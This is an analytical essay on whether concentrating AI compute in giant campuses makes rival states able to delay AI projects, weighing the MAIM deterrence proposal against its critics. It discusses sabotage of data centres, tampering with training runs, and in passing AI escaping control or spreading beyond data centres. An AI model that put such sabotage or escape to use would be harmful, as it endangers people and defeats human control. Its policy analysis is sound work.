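# Concentrated AI campuses and dispersed computing power: does concentration make AI projects easier to delay?

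## What AI data centres do and what it means to delay a project

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of chips specialised for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. "Compute" means both the capacity of installed chips to do calculations and the amount of calculation a particular job uses. The largest sites now draw about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a mid-sized city, but most of a country's AI chips are spread across many smaller sites. Since 2025, strategists have argued over whether one state could hold back another's leading AI projects by disabling a few very large sites, and how much of the country's compute it would have to disable. The answer depends on which jobs run at the large sites and on what "hold back" means.

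### What a lab uses its compute for

An AI lab uses its compute for three things: final training runs, experiments (with the rest of its research), and inference. A final training run produces the model with a name, and inference runs a finished model for customers or for the lab's own staff. Before the final run, a lab runs experiments at various scales, uses existing models to write practice material for new ones ("synthetic data"), and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, argue that the usual division into training and inference leaves out most of the development work.

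The final training run takes a small share of a developer's compute spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The final runs of released models took roughly $500 million, or 7% of the combined total. The totals are approximate because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year was over. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final run's share of the calculations done is probably higher than its share of spending.

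A training run that takes a small share of the budget can still occupy a very large machine. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, OpenAI's biggest run of that period, used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

Inference has grown since then, though more at some companies than at others. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At Anthropic, serving customers took at most 27% of compute costs in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%, according to calculations from the company's stock-market filing in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The 66% includes Anthropic's internal use of its finished models, which is strictly speaking inference, so the two companies' figures are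 not exactly comparable.

The filing also describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". This may matter more for delay than the percentages, because a lab that manages its chips as one pool can move some from customers or experiments to a training run that has lost its own. Anthropic's ability to do this is limited because its pool mixes chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and a job written for one kind takes time to move to another.

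### Why a large training run needs its chips close together

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in many small steps. In each step, every chip uses a different slice of the training data to calculate which way each parameter should move. The chips then combine their results and all apply the same update before the next step begins. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part holds up the entire job while the other chips sit idle.

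Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a very large future training run that would last 100 days and need about 1.8 million updates to the model, or roughly one every five seconds. Each update requires exchanging a value for every parameter, and the largest models have trillions of parameters. In one second, a good office internet connection could send the values for about 560 million parameters, which is thousands of times too few for the largest models.

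A second difficulty is that a large model does not fit on one chip. Engineers therefore split its layers, and even single multiplications, across many chips, which must exchange partial results many times within each step. Distance matters most for these exchanges. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light a key bottleneck and explains that the company's new data centre near Atlanta has two storeys partly to shorten the cables. Each rack there holds up to 72 chips that share memory, and a single network connects hundreds of thousands of chips.

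For years, then, a bigger training run meant a bigger site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI supercomputer as a system that can train large models and stands on one contiguous campus. It reports that the leading system in January 2019 had 27,648 chips, while the leading system in March 2025 had 200,000 and needed 300 megawatts.

The requirement is strictest for pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. It is looser for inference, which answers separate requests, and for experiments, which are mostly many smaller jobs. It is also looser for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that reinforces the model's successful attempts at tasks, because much of that work consists of running copies of the model in parallel. Epoch AI expects this kind of work and the generation of synthetic data to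 use much of the compute in future large clusters. If so, the share of a lab's work that has to be in one place is shrinking, even as the sites grow.

### Three ways to arrange the chips

The first arrangement is the single giant campus. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they stand near each other, as a rule of thumb within 10 kilometres, and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings may or may not share a network, so a gigawatt campus is not necessarily one computer running one job. Developers like single campuses because the engineering is simpler, they deal with one set of permits, and any training method, including future ones, will work there. Electricity is the main limit, because few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer.

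Microsoft says it uses the second arrangement, in which several campuses work on one training run over dedicated fibre, because power and land are in short supply. Its Atlanta site, which opened in October 2025, has a direct link to a sister site in Wisconsin, and Microsoft says the two can support a single job. Epoch AI disagrees with the older view in the field that a large pre-training run needs one contiguous site, but it still expects companies to choose a single campus wherever they can get the power. It also warns that the links add points of failure. A linked run might therefore stop more easily than a run on one campus, even though the lab would have more chips left if it lost a site.

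The third arrangement is the ordinary cloud, such as Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*, the company clusters its data centres in regions around the world, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and physical security. Zones in a region are many kilometres apart but all within 100 kilometres of each other, close enough for a customer to keep identical live copies of its data in two of them. AWS's *Availability Zones*, a guide for engineers, explains that the company designs zones so that one power failure, fire, flood or earthquake does not hit two at once. AWS has 123 zones in 39 regions, but that count covers every kind of computing, from web shops to payroll, so it does not show where the AI chips are.

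Cloud sites of this sort run huge numbers of unrelated programs for many customers, so losing one building interrupts only the programs in it. A single training run is not divided this way. The same company often has all three arrangements. Microsoft has connected its new campuses to its older AI supercomputers and the rest of its cloud so that it can move work among them.

### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

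The size of a site can be measured in two ways, of which electrical power is the easier to observe from outside. The useful figure is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the power of the whole facility by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and by 1.4 for other owners, unless Epoch AI has better evidence for a particular site.

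The other unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), measures computing speed. One H100e is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 doing arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training uses this number format. Any other chip's rating in H100e is its peak speed divided by that of the H100.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a Memphis campus owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1,475,000 H100e of computing capacity.

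- Whole facility, using the 1.4 multiplier: 1,246 MW × 1.4 ≈ 1,740 MW.
- Peak speed: 1,475,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10²¹ operations per second.
- IT power per H100e: 1,246,000,000 W ÷ 1,475,000 ≈ 845 W.

A real H100, with its share of the server and the network, needs well over a kilowatt. The Memphis campus must therefore hold newer chips that do more calculation per watt, and fewer than 1.475 million of them. Power per H100e differs between owners. An Amazon campus that uses the company's own Trainium chips has 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100e, or about 1,270 watts for each, so a gigawatt at Memphis provides about 50% more compute than a gigawatt there. A site's share of a country's AI capacity can therefore differ a good deal depending on whether it is measured in gigawatts or H100e.

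Both numbers are estimates. Epoch AI often works from satellite photographs of cooling equipment, and expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. H100e also measures peak performance. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves between 15% and 35% of the chips' theoretical maximum. At 30%, the Memphis campus would perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations if every chip worked on one job for 100 days. That is about fifteen times the total used to train Grok 4, which Epoch AI called the largest training run so far when it published its study of decentralised training.

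### Four meanings of delay

A delay is the time between when an event happens and when it would otherwise have happened. The debate over AI sites mixes up four different events.

The smallest delay is the interruption of one training run. During training, labs save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so a run that stops loses the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time needed to repair the site or move the job elsewhere.

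The delay to a lab is how much later it reaches a given amount of compute, or a given quality of model. This depends on what other chips the lab can get. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so either could in principle rent replacements from another company, if any has capacity to spare.

Lowering a country's compute means reducing the total H100e across all owners until the lost capacity is rebuilt. The loss is stated as a percentage and a number of months.

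The last kind of delay is to a level of capability, meaning how much later anyone in the country has a model that can do a particular thing. It depends on compute, but also on ideas and on how many labs are close behind the leader. Followers may need less compute than pioneers, because they can see which ideas worked. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their figures but were unsure, because MiniMax's spending fits the theory and Z.ai's does not.

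An interruption can cause hardly any delay in the other three senses, as an invented case shows. Suppose a country has 10 million H100e and its leading lab uses 1 million of them. On one campus, 300,000 are 60 days into a 100-day final run when an electrical fault shuts the site for three weeks without damaging anything. The lab has a checkpoint stored elsewhere, so it suspends some experiments to free 300,000 suitable chips at another site and resumes the run after five days. The run finishes on day 105. Over the year the lab has lost 6.3 million chip-days out of 365 million, or 1.7%, and the country has lost 0.17%. The country's stock of chips is unchanged. A second lab, unaffected by the fault, releases a model of similar ability in the month it had planned.

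This result depends on the spare chips and the stored checkpoint. Without the spare chips, the run would have waited the full three weeks. If the fault had struck a site that ran only experiments, the final run would have finished on time, and the disruption would have affected the next model instead.

### Why a state might want to delay a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from two reasons governments could have to fear a rival's AI project. The rival may gain an overwhelming military and economic advantage, or it may lose control of what it has built, which would endanger everyone. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

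Hendrycks and colleagues call the situation they foresee Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Every state knows this, so none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because they consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage, with large data centres among the vulnerable parts. They suggest that the resulting stalemate may postpone superintelligence.

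That is a claim about delay in the fourth sense, postponing a capability, whereas the sabotage they have in mind would hit particular projects and sites. The threat deters only to the extent that such sabotage would postpone the capability. A government that expected sabotage to delay its project by five days, like the training run in the invented case, would have little reason to hold back.

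## The case that giant campuses make AI projects easy to delay

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider AI projects easy to disrupt partly because a rival could try many methods. According to a summary in Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, they expect covert interference first, then open cyberattacks, and then perhaps physical strikes on data centres. They think such strikes will probably be unnecessary, so their case for easy sabotage does not depend on them.

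AI projects depend on hardware, and while a lab can keep copies of its code and half-trained model anywhere, it cannot copy its chips. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), both of the Center for AI Safety, write that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, so a gigawatt campus has to shed about a gigawatt of heat for as long as it runs, which makes it hard to bury or hide. Epoch AI can make its estimates from satellite images because the cooling equipment is visible.

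Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most labs is lax, so a well-resourced state can find out what a project is doing. They also think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years, which would delay a lab in replacing anything it lost. A lab could defend itself against these threats, but doing so would take a lot of time and effort, and it would lose ground to competitors that had not done the same.

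They also believe that rivals would have time to act. The route to superintelligence that worries them most is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems does AI research without humans and each generation designs the next. They say that in most projections this process takes months to years to produce superintelligence.

### The argument as five premises

The argument has five premises, and evidence could show most of them to be true or false.

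1. Frontier work needs very large sites. This is empirical. It would be false if labs could train the most capable models across many smaller sites, or if the work that matters most did not need a large site at all.
2. Rivals can find these sites and learn what happens inside them. The part about finding them is testable, and outside researchers have already located the largest campuses. The part about what happens inside is harder to check, because the intelligence agencies that know do not publish.
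3. Rivals can disable the sites, and the owners cannot protect them quickly. This is empirical too. Iran struck a handful of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, and Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes such buildings as protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. The strikes are weaker evidence about a gigawatt campus on the soil of a nuclear power.
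4. A project that loses its sites falls behind by long enough to matter. This is empirical, since researchers can measure rebuilding times and the supply of spare chips.
5. The rival is willing to act, and the project's government believes that it is. This is a judgement about intentions. Past crises can inform it, but no measurement will settle it.

If all five hold, a rival can credibly threaten to set back any project that frightens it.

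In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states would be willing to threaten rival AI projects. They suggest that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China came close to superintelligence, and they expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to react in much the same way to an American project. They think Russia has little chance of getting the technology first, and a state with no leading lab of its own loses little if everyone's labs come under threat.

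### How long a setback would have to last

The premise about falling behind is vague until someone says how much delay is enough. Suppose, for example, that the leading American lab will reach some dangerous capability in 12 months, a second American lab in 14, and the best Chinese lab in 18.

- Sabotage costs the leading lab eight months. It arrives in month 20, but the second lab still arrives in month 14. The United States has lost two months.
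- Sabotage costs both American labs eight months. They arrive in months 20 and 22, and China gets there first, in month 18. The capability appears six months later than it would have, in another country.
- Sabotage costs both American labs three years. China still arrives in month 18, so the capability appears no later than in the case before.

The argument is strong when a rival only wants to stop a short lead from turning into dominance, because the setback then needs to last about as long as the lead. The American lead over China is probably a matter of months, according to two critics of MAIM whom Hendrycks and Khoja cite. But the rival would also have to delay every lab close behind the leader, so it would have to disable more than one lab's campus.

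Postponing the capability for everyone is much harder. Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence will do this by holding off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify. In the invented case, that could happen only if China restrained itself. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the writing on MAIM, Oscar Delaney thinks China would probably provoke the United States into escalating if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He adds that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself in return for an American slowdown.

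Delaney also put numbers on the argument. He breaks it into three claims about governments and gives his confidence in each, assuming that the claims before it are true:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70%.
- China will then act, and its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months: 60%.
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war: 60%.

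Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25, so Delaney puts the chance that MAIM plays out as described at about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, and multiplying them doesn't make them more reliable. Data centres matter to the second figure, which depends on both China's will and its ability to delay American AI by six months. Good evidence that even successful attacks would cause a much shorter delay would lower that figure, whatever China intended. Among the arguments Delaney lists in the other direction is that compute is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage.

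### Remote, reachable and open to inspection

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if vulnerability keeps the peace, governments should preserve it. Their resulting advice sounds strange for a country's most expensive industrial sites.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists building AI data centres away from cities among the requirements of a stable MAIM regime, along with clear escalation protocols and transparency about AI infrastructure. The immediate purpose is to spare bystanders if an attack comes. Delaney adds that remote sites lower the risk of escalation. A strike that killed hundreds of people in a city would invite a military response, so a government might never dare to order one, and its rival, knowing this, would discount the threat. A threat to destroy machines in a remote area is more believable because carrying it out would be less terrible.

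Attacking a campus is dangerous even when it is far from cities. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim may see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening AI development in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation, which does not rule out all defence of the sites. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation and works as long as each side's weapons survive an attack, but MAIM threatens pre-emption, so it works only as long as the project stays within a rival's reach. A state that put its AI project beyond reach would therefore seem to be preparing a bid for dominance.

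Protecting AI projects from sabotage could also make the remaining threats more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. By similar logic, Delaney concludes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want data centres to reach security level 5, the standard intended to keep out the most capable states, because weaker security lets rivals see more and leaves them options short of physical attack.

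Inspection addresses the opposite danger, that a rival attacks a harmless site. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that serve ordinary customers, so that the ordinary ones do not become targets. They propose AI-assisted inspections that would confirm, without exposing a project's code, that it is keeping to its declared limits. They also propose tamper-evident camera feeds to show that declared chips are still on site.

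Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments have reason to accept all this because refusing has drawbacks too. A state that races anyway must spend heavily on hardening its projects, even if nobody ever attacks them, which takes money and effort away from research. It also confirms to its rivals what it is after. The argument has some force, since it means that the threat alone could slow a project somewhat. How much depends on the price of hardening, for which they give no figure.

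The advice also depends on what a government wants. Delaney notes that someone who prefers an American race over MAIM should recommend the reverse: hardening the data centres in advance, investing in training spread over many sites, and committing the country to severe retaliation. Both sides therefore have a reason to care whether labs can do without giant campuses, and for supporters of MAIM, that ability threatens the whole arrangement.

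### What a rival must be able to watch and stop

Critics of the whole scheme include Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis accepts its premise that states will not let a rival race unopposed, and tries to work out what a threat would need to succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could destroy humanity, published his analysis, *Refining MAIM*, in April 2025.

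Abecassis borrows from the literature on military deterrence, in which a state draws a red line and threatens a response if another state crosses it. He requires that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and that the deterring state can monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The deterring state must be believably able and willing to carry out its threat. The other state must stand to lose more from the threatened response than it hopes to gain, and its leaders must respond to losses and gains.

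Abecassis's most serious objection is about monitoring. The red line Hendrycks has proposed is the intelligence recursion itself, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. Some people expect a recursion to go too fast for outsiders to notice and respond. A state could also move towards a recursion by automating a little more research each month, never taking a step large enough to justify an attack. And because AI abilities are general and hard to predict, even for developers, a foreign government watching from a distance has little hope of knowing when a model has become good enough to matter.

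A gigawatt campus is easy to see, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the AI systems running there are answering customers' questions or designing their successors. Inspections could reveal the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish a violation that it cannot yet detect.

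Stopping a project, which Abecassis calls interdiction, requires coverage, meaning that an attack has to reach enough of the hardware to halt the work. He notes that AI compute may be spread across many sites, chip types and operators, so defenders could notice an attack and contain it before it reached most of the machines. He expects sabotage to slow a project rather than stop it, and doubts that delay alone would deter a state that believed its survival was at stake.

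Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, so that a threat could apply to the manufacture of advanced chips or to the concentration of compute in data centres that frontier development requires. The original version of MAIM treats the campus as a place where a forbidden project may be under way, whereas his amendment would forbid gathering so much compute in one place at all. Outsiders could detect this from the construction and the power supply, long before any dangerous model existed. They could also act before a lab had a finished model, which it could copy and store far from the campus that trained it. Abecassis acknowledges that the earlier line would hold up advanced AI in general and delay its other benefits.

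Other work on halting AI supports the idea that concentration makes AI easier to stop. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems that exist only in data centres is relatively straightforward technically, while shutting down systems that have spread to personal computers and other hardware would be much harder. But that judgement concerns emergency measures against dangerous AI, and switching off a data centre in one's own country is a different task from disabling one in a rival's.

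Abecassis's amendment makes monitoring easier, but it relies more heavily on the premise that frontier work needs very large sites. If a lab could do the same work on compute spread across ordinary cloud buildings, it could reach superintelligence without crossing a threshold based on concentration, and his first requirement would fail. He gives no figure for how much compute in one place would count. A one-gigawatt threshold would miss a lab that trained across ten smaller sites, and a threshold low enough to catch that lab would also cover a lot of ordinary cloud computing.

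## The case that a country's compute cannot be held down for long

Critics of MAIM mostly accept that a rival could damage a campus. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, grants that developers cannot currently defend against sabotage or a military strike by a determined state, and that either would probably stop work at a particular data centre almost at once. But critics argue that the country could recover in the following months, because it would still have its other sites, its engineers, copies of its models and its orders for new chips. It could continue the work elsewhere or in protected sites, replace the lost chips, give its leading lab priority for the remaining ones, and manage with less compute as algorithms improve.

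If enough of this works, one attack gains a rival very little time. To hold down the country's compute, the rival would have to attack repeatedly, risking war each time. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, makes most of this case in a single paragraph and gives no times or quantities. The strength of the case depends on how each part would work in practice.

### How many sites a rival would have to reach

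Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), writing for RAND, an American research institution, answered Hendrycks and colleagues within the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Their central objection, which Mazarr later repeated in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, was that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. On this view, the threat is empty because the state making it could not carry it out.

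The objection is stronger against some aims than others, because the number of sites doesn't show how compute is divided among them. Suppose a country has 300 AI sites and the ten largest hold 40% of its compute. A rival that disabled those ten would remove 40% of the compute while leaving 290 sites untouched. A rival may need to target hundreds of sites to hold down all of the country's compute, but it would need fewer targets to interrupt the leading lab's biggest training run.

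The critics' case applies to everything short of nuclear war. Delaney notes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics and power grids so widely that AI development would be set back by years, and dispersing the chips within the country would help little. He also thinks China is far less likely to do this than to use cyberattacks.

Abecassis, writing for MIRI, similarly doubts how much of the hardware an attack could reach. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. He also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which participants act out an AI race. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development on both sides. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks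 or even physical strikes halted it. He admits that the sample is small, and such games mostly reflect what their players and referees already believe about sabotage.

### Dispersing the work or protecting it

Wildeford and Delaney argue that cloud computing and decentralised training are making AI development less dependent on particular buildings. Microsoft says that two of its campuses can share one job, though how far labs can extend this is a technical question. Labs can more easily move work done in many small jobs, such as experiments and inference.

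Dispersal has drawbacks even where it works. *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures* quotes Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, who thinks that many small data centres with scattered backups are more resilient. But he adds that they are harder to build, more costly to maintain and less effective, because operators have to keep the data current in many places. He was talking about ordinary data. The problem is worse for a training run, since every site needs the latest version of a model that changes every few seconds.

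Wildeford and Delaney also suggest that a sufficiently motivated military project could move into hardened underground data centres. The practical evidence favours Hendrycks and Khoja, who think frontier sites are too large and hot to bury easily. The trade newsletter Data Center Richness describes underground data centres as an expensive niche that suits only some customers and places, and most of them occupy existing caves, mines and military shelters. Guidepost Solutions' *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (2026) quotes John Bekisz as saying that few companies were building underground after Iran's strikes on cloud sites in the Gulf, while many were adding protection to buildings above ground.

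Defending against cyberattacks may be easier, because a lab can copy a software fix to all its sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security standards for frontier projects to rise, and they think such projects may be able to use large numbers of AI systems to fix bugs. They also note that cyberattacks have rarely had a great effect, even in wars involving the most capable states. But they say that AI companies are generally believed to be at level 2 or 3 on the five-level security scale and are unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. A lab that started improving its security only when a crisis broke out would probably be too late.

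In another reply, a defender of MAIM commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states which value mutual vulnerability could agree to keep their compute centralised even if the technology no longer required it. But MAIM is supposed to bring about that kind of agreement, so the suggestion helps little until one exists.

### Replacing lost chips

Wildeford and Delaney say that a country can rebuild destroyed data centres. The main reason to expect a quick recovery is that when a country adds chips very fast, its older chips soon make up a small part of its stock. If the stock doubles every year and a rival destroys a quarter of it, the country is back to its old total in about four months, provided new chips keep arriving as planned.

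The case depends mostly on the assumption about new chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja's point about fragile supply chains counts against that assumption. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run a national effort, raises the same concern. It says that factories in Taiwan make and package most AI chips, and that moving the supply chains to the United States will take years. It also warns that a project built from existing components might contain hidden Chinese sabotage from the start, in which case replacement parts could have the same problem.

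The supply of new chips might also fail when it is most needed. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if the two countries were fighting over Taiwan. That war would probably also stop shipments of new chips from Taiwan. Growth in compute is a good reason to expect a fast recovery from an isolated act of sabotage in peacetime, but a much weaker one during a war over Taiwan.

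### Giving the surviving chips to one lab

A country can also move chips it already has. Wildeford and Delaney note that a lab could move its training to another facility after losing its original one. Abecassis adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during pre-training, so they might notice interference long before training ends and could return to a copy saved before the damage.

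If the lab had no spare chips, it would need another company's. No single person in the United States decides whether it gets them, because, as Delaney points out, independent private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. But he expects the government to take a more active role if China starts attacking. An attack might therefore give the government the reason and public support to pool the country's compute, which it would struggle to do in peacetime. That would be a bad result for a rival whose greatest fear is a single American project using all the country's chips.

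Reallocating compute to a lab takes it from other users and doesn't restore what the country has lost. Delaney argues that China's smaller stock of compute might keep it from competing with the United States even if it had the same models. A similar limit would apply to an American lab that finished training on borrowed chips and then had few left to run the model. How much this would matter depends on how much compute the leader needs and how much is left.

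Sabotage could also do harm that spare chips would not repair. Delaney notes that China might insert malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust its own models for sensitive work, including the military uses that make a lead valuable. Restoring an earlier copy of the model helps only if the lab knows when the tampering began.

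### Needing less compute over time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence could slow AI but is unlikely to halt it permanently. Part of AI progress comes from better algorithms and hardware, neither of which depends on gathering huge numbers of chips in one place. They expect that these gains, along with progress in distributed training, will eventually make it possible to go beyond the current frontier without big data centres, though they don't say when.

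If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a lab that loses half the compute it planned to use for a training run reaches that capability one year late, or six months late if the requirement halves every six months. Sabotaging data centres would not take away algorithms that researchers already know.

Two things weaken the argument. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use a lot of compute, so a large loss would slow the improvements that are supposed to make up for it. New algorithms also often spread. If a rival learns the same methods, both it and the lab that lost its chips reach the capability sooner, and the lab doesn't regain its lead. The argument supports the claim that nobody can postpone a capability forever much better than the claim that sabotage would fail to close a gap between two countries.

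Barnett and Scher (2025), who favour an international halt to AI development, also think the current vulnerability may be temporary. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, they say that mutual threats of sabotage can keep AI progress slow only if states can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. They write that both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think even a temporary delay would have some value, since it would allow time for safety research and for governments to prepare.

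### Delaney's six-month test

Delaney's estimate of about 25% for MAIM as a whole includes his second claim, that China will act, which counts as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months.

Almost all his considerations for the second claim concern China's willingness to act. He discusses its distrust of American promises, its fear of escalation, its hope of catching up quickly, and the lack of clear red lines. He explains the 60% by saying that the strategic logic seems strong but that starting such attacks may be psychologically and institutionally difficult. He doesn't discuss how long it would take to rebuild a campus or move a training run. So the figure mainly reflects his view of China's willingness to attack, even though the definition also requires the attacks to work.

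He discusses the physical side instead under his third claim, that the United States will back down. He says the United States might keep racing despite attacks if AI development could continue underground or through distributed training. He replies that compute is centralised at present, and that China might catch up while the United States was building its defences. He puts this claim at 60%, partly because he expects that a determined China could sabotage American AI "somewhat effectively" without nuclear weapons.

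A country's ability to recover therefore affects two of the three figures in the same direction. A reader who thought American compute would recover quickly might lower the second figure to 30% and the third to 40%, which would make the product 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.08. Someone who thought recovery would take years could raise both. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent in order to multiply them, though he acknowledges that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The 25% is best read as a summary of his judgement about governments, and the question of recovery is still mostly open.

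### What Hendrycks and Khoja answer

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that even a believable threat might not deter a state, because giving up its AI project would be about as bad for it as having the project sabotaged. Quick recovery strengthens this objection, because an attack might set the state back only some months, while stopping would mean losing everything it hoped to gain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the other state keeps racing. Rivals could start with mild interference and increase it, which would show the racing state how worried they were. They could also reserve their most severe threats for the most dangerous work, above all the intelligence recursion, giving a state determined to continue a reason to choose less risky methods. The cost of hardening would also burden the project.

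This answer is a partial concession. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that no state would in practice pursue dominance at all costs against such a response. But their fallback is a threat that makes racing slower, more expensive and perhaps safer, which is compatible with most of what the critics say about recovery.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the critics' comparison of MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney list the features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as knowing who attacked and being able to strike back after being hit, and find most of them missing or doubtful for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM needs neither attribution nor the ability to retaliate, because it threatens pre-emption, and the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They seem right about attribution, but their reply doesn't show that the sabotage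 would last, which is what matters for compute.

### Hardening and dispersal as policy

The critics' case supports Delaney's advice to those who want the United States to keep racing, to harden data centres and invest in distributed training before any crisis. Both measures are slow. Linking campuses, for example, takes fibre, software and practice that a government cannot add in the weeks after a strike. Wildeford and Delaney describe the aim as deterrence by denial, which means making an attack so unlikely to succeed that nobody tries it. They would combine it with threats of massive retaliation and secrecy about American AI progress. They call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules, and it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory.

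Delaney's list for the same people also includes convincing China that the United States does not plan to crush it, which will be difficult if the United States hides its progress and protects its labs.

Researchers at RAND recommend similar physical measures for a different purpose. Mazarr wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, gather better intelligence on them, and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. His main recommendation is resilience, which includes dispersing, concealing, defending and hardening AI infrastructure and building in spare capacity, so that no one could expect a first strike to succeed. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise calls for a more resilient AI ecosystem and says that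 its strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to restrict its pace.

Mazarr compares this to the Cold War, when each side kept the peace by making sure its weapons would survive a first strike. The comparison works only if protected AI sites are like protected missiles. A missile can sit in a silo for decades without changing the balance of power, but a protected AI lab keeps improving its models and may be building what its rival fears. Mazarr argues that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment will give one side total dominance. If he is right, protecting compute is a sensible precaution that poses little threat to others. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, the same protection would let a country gain that overwhelming lead without interference.

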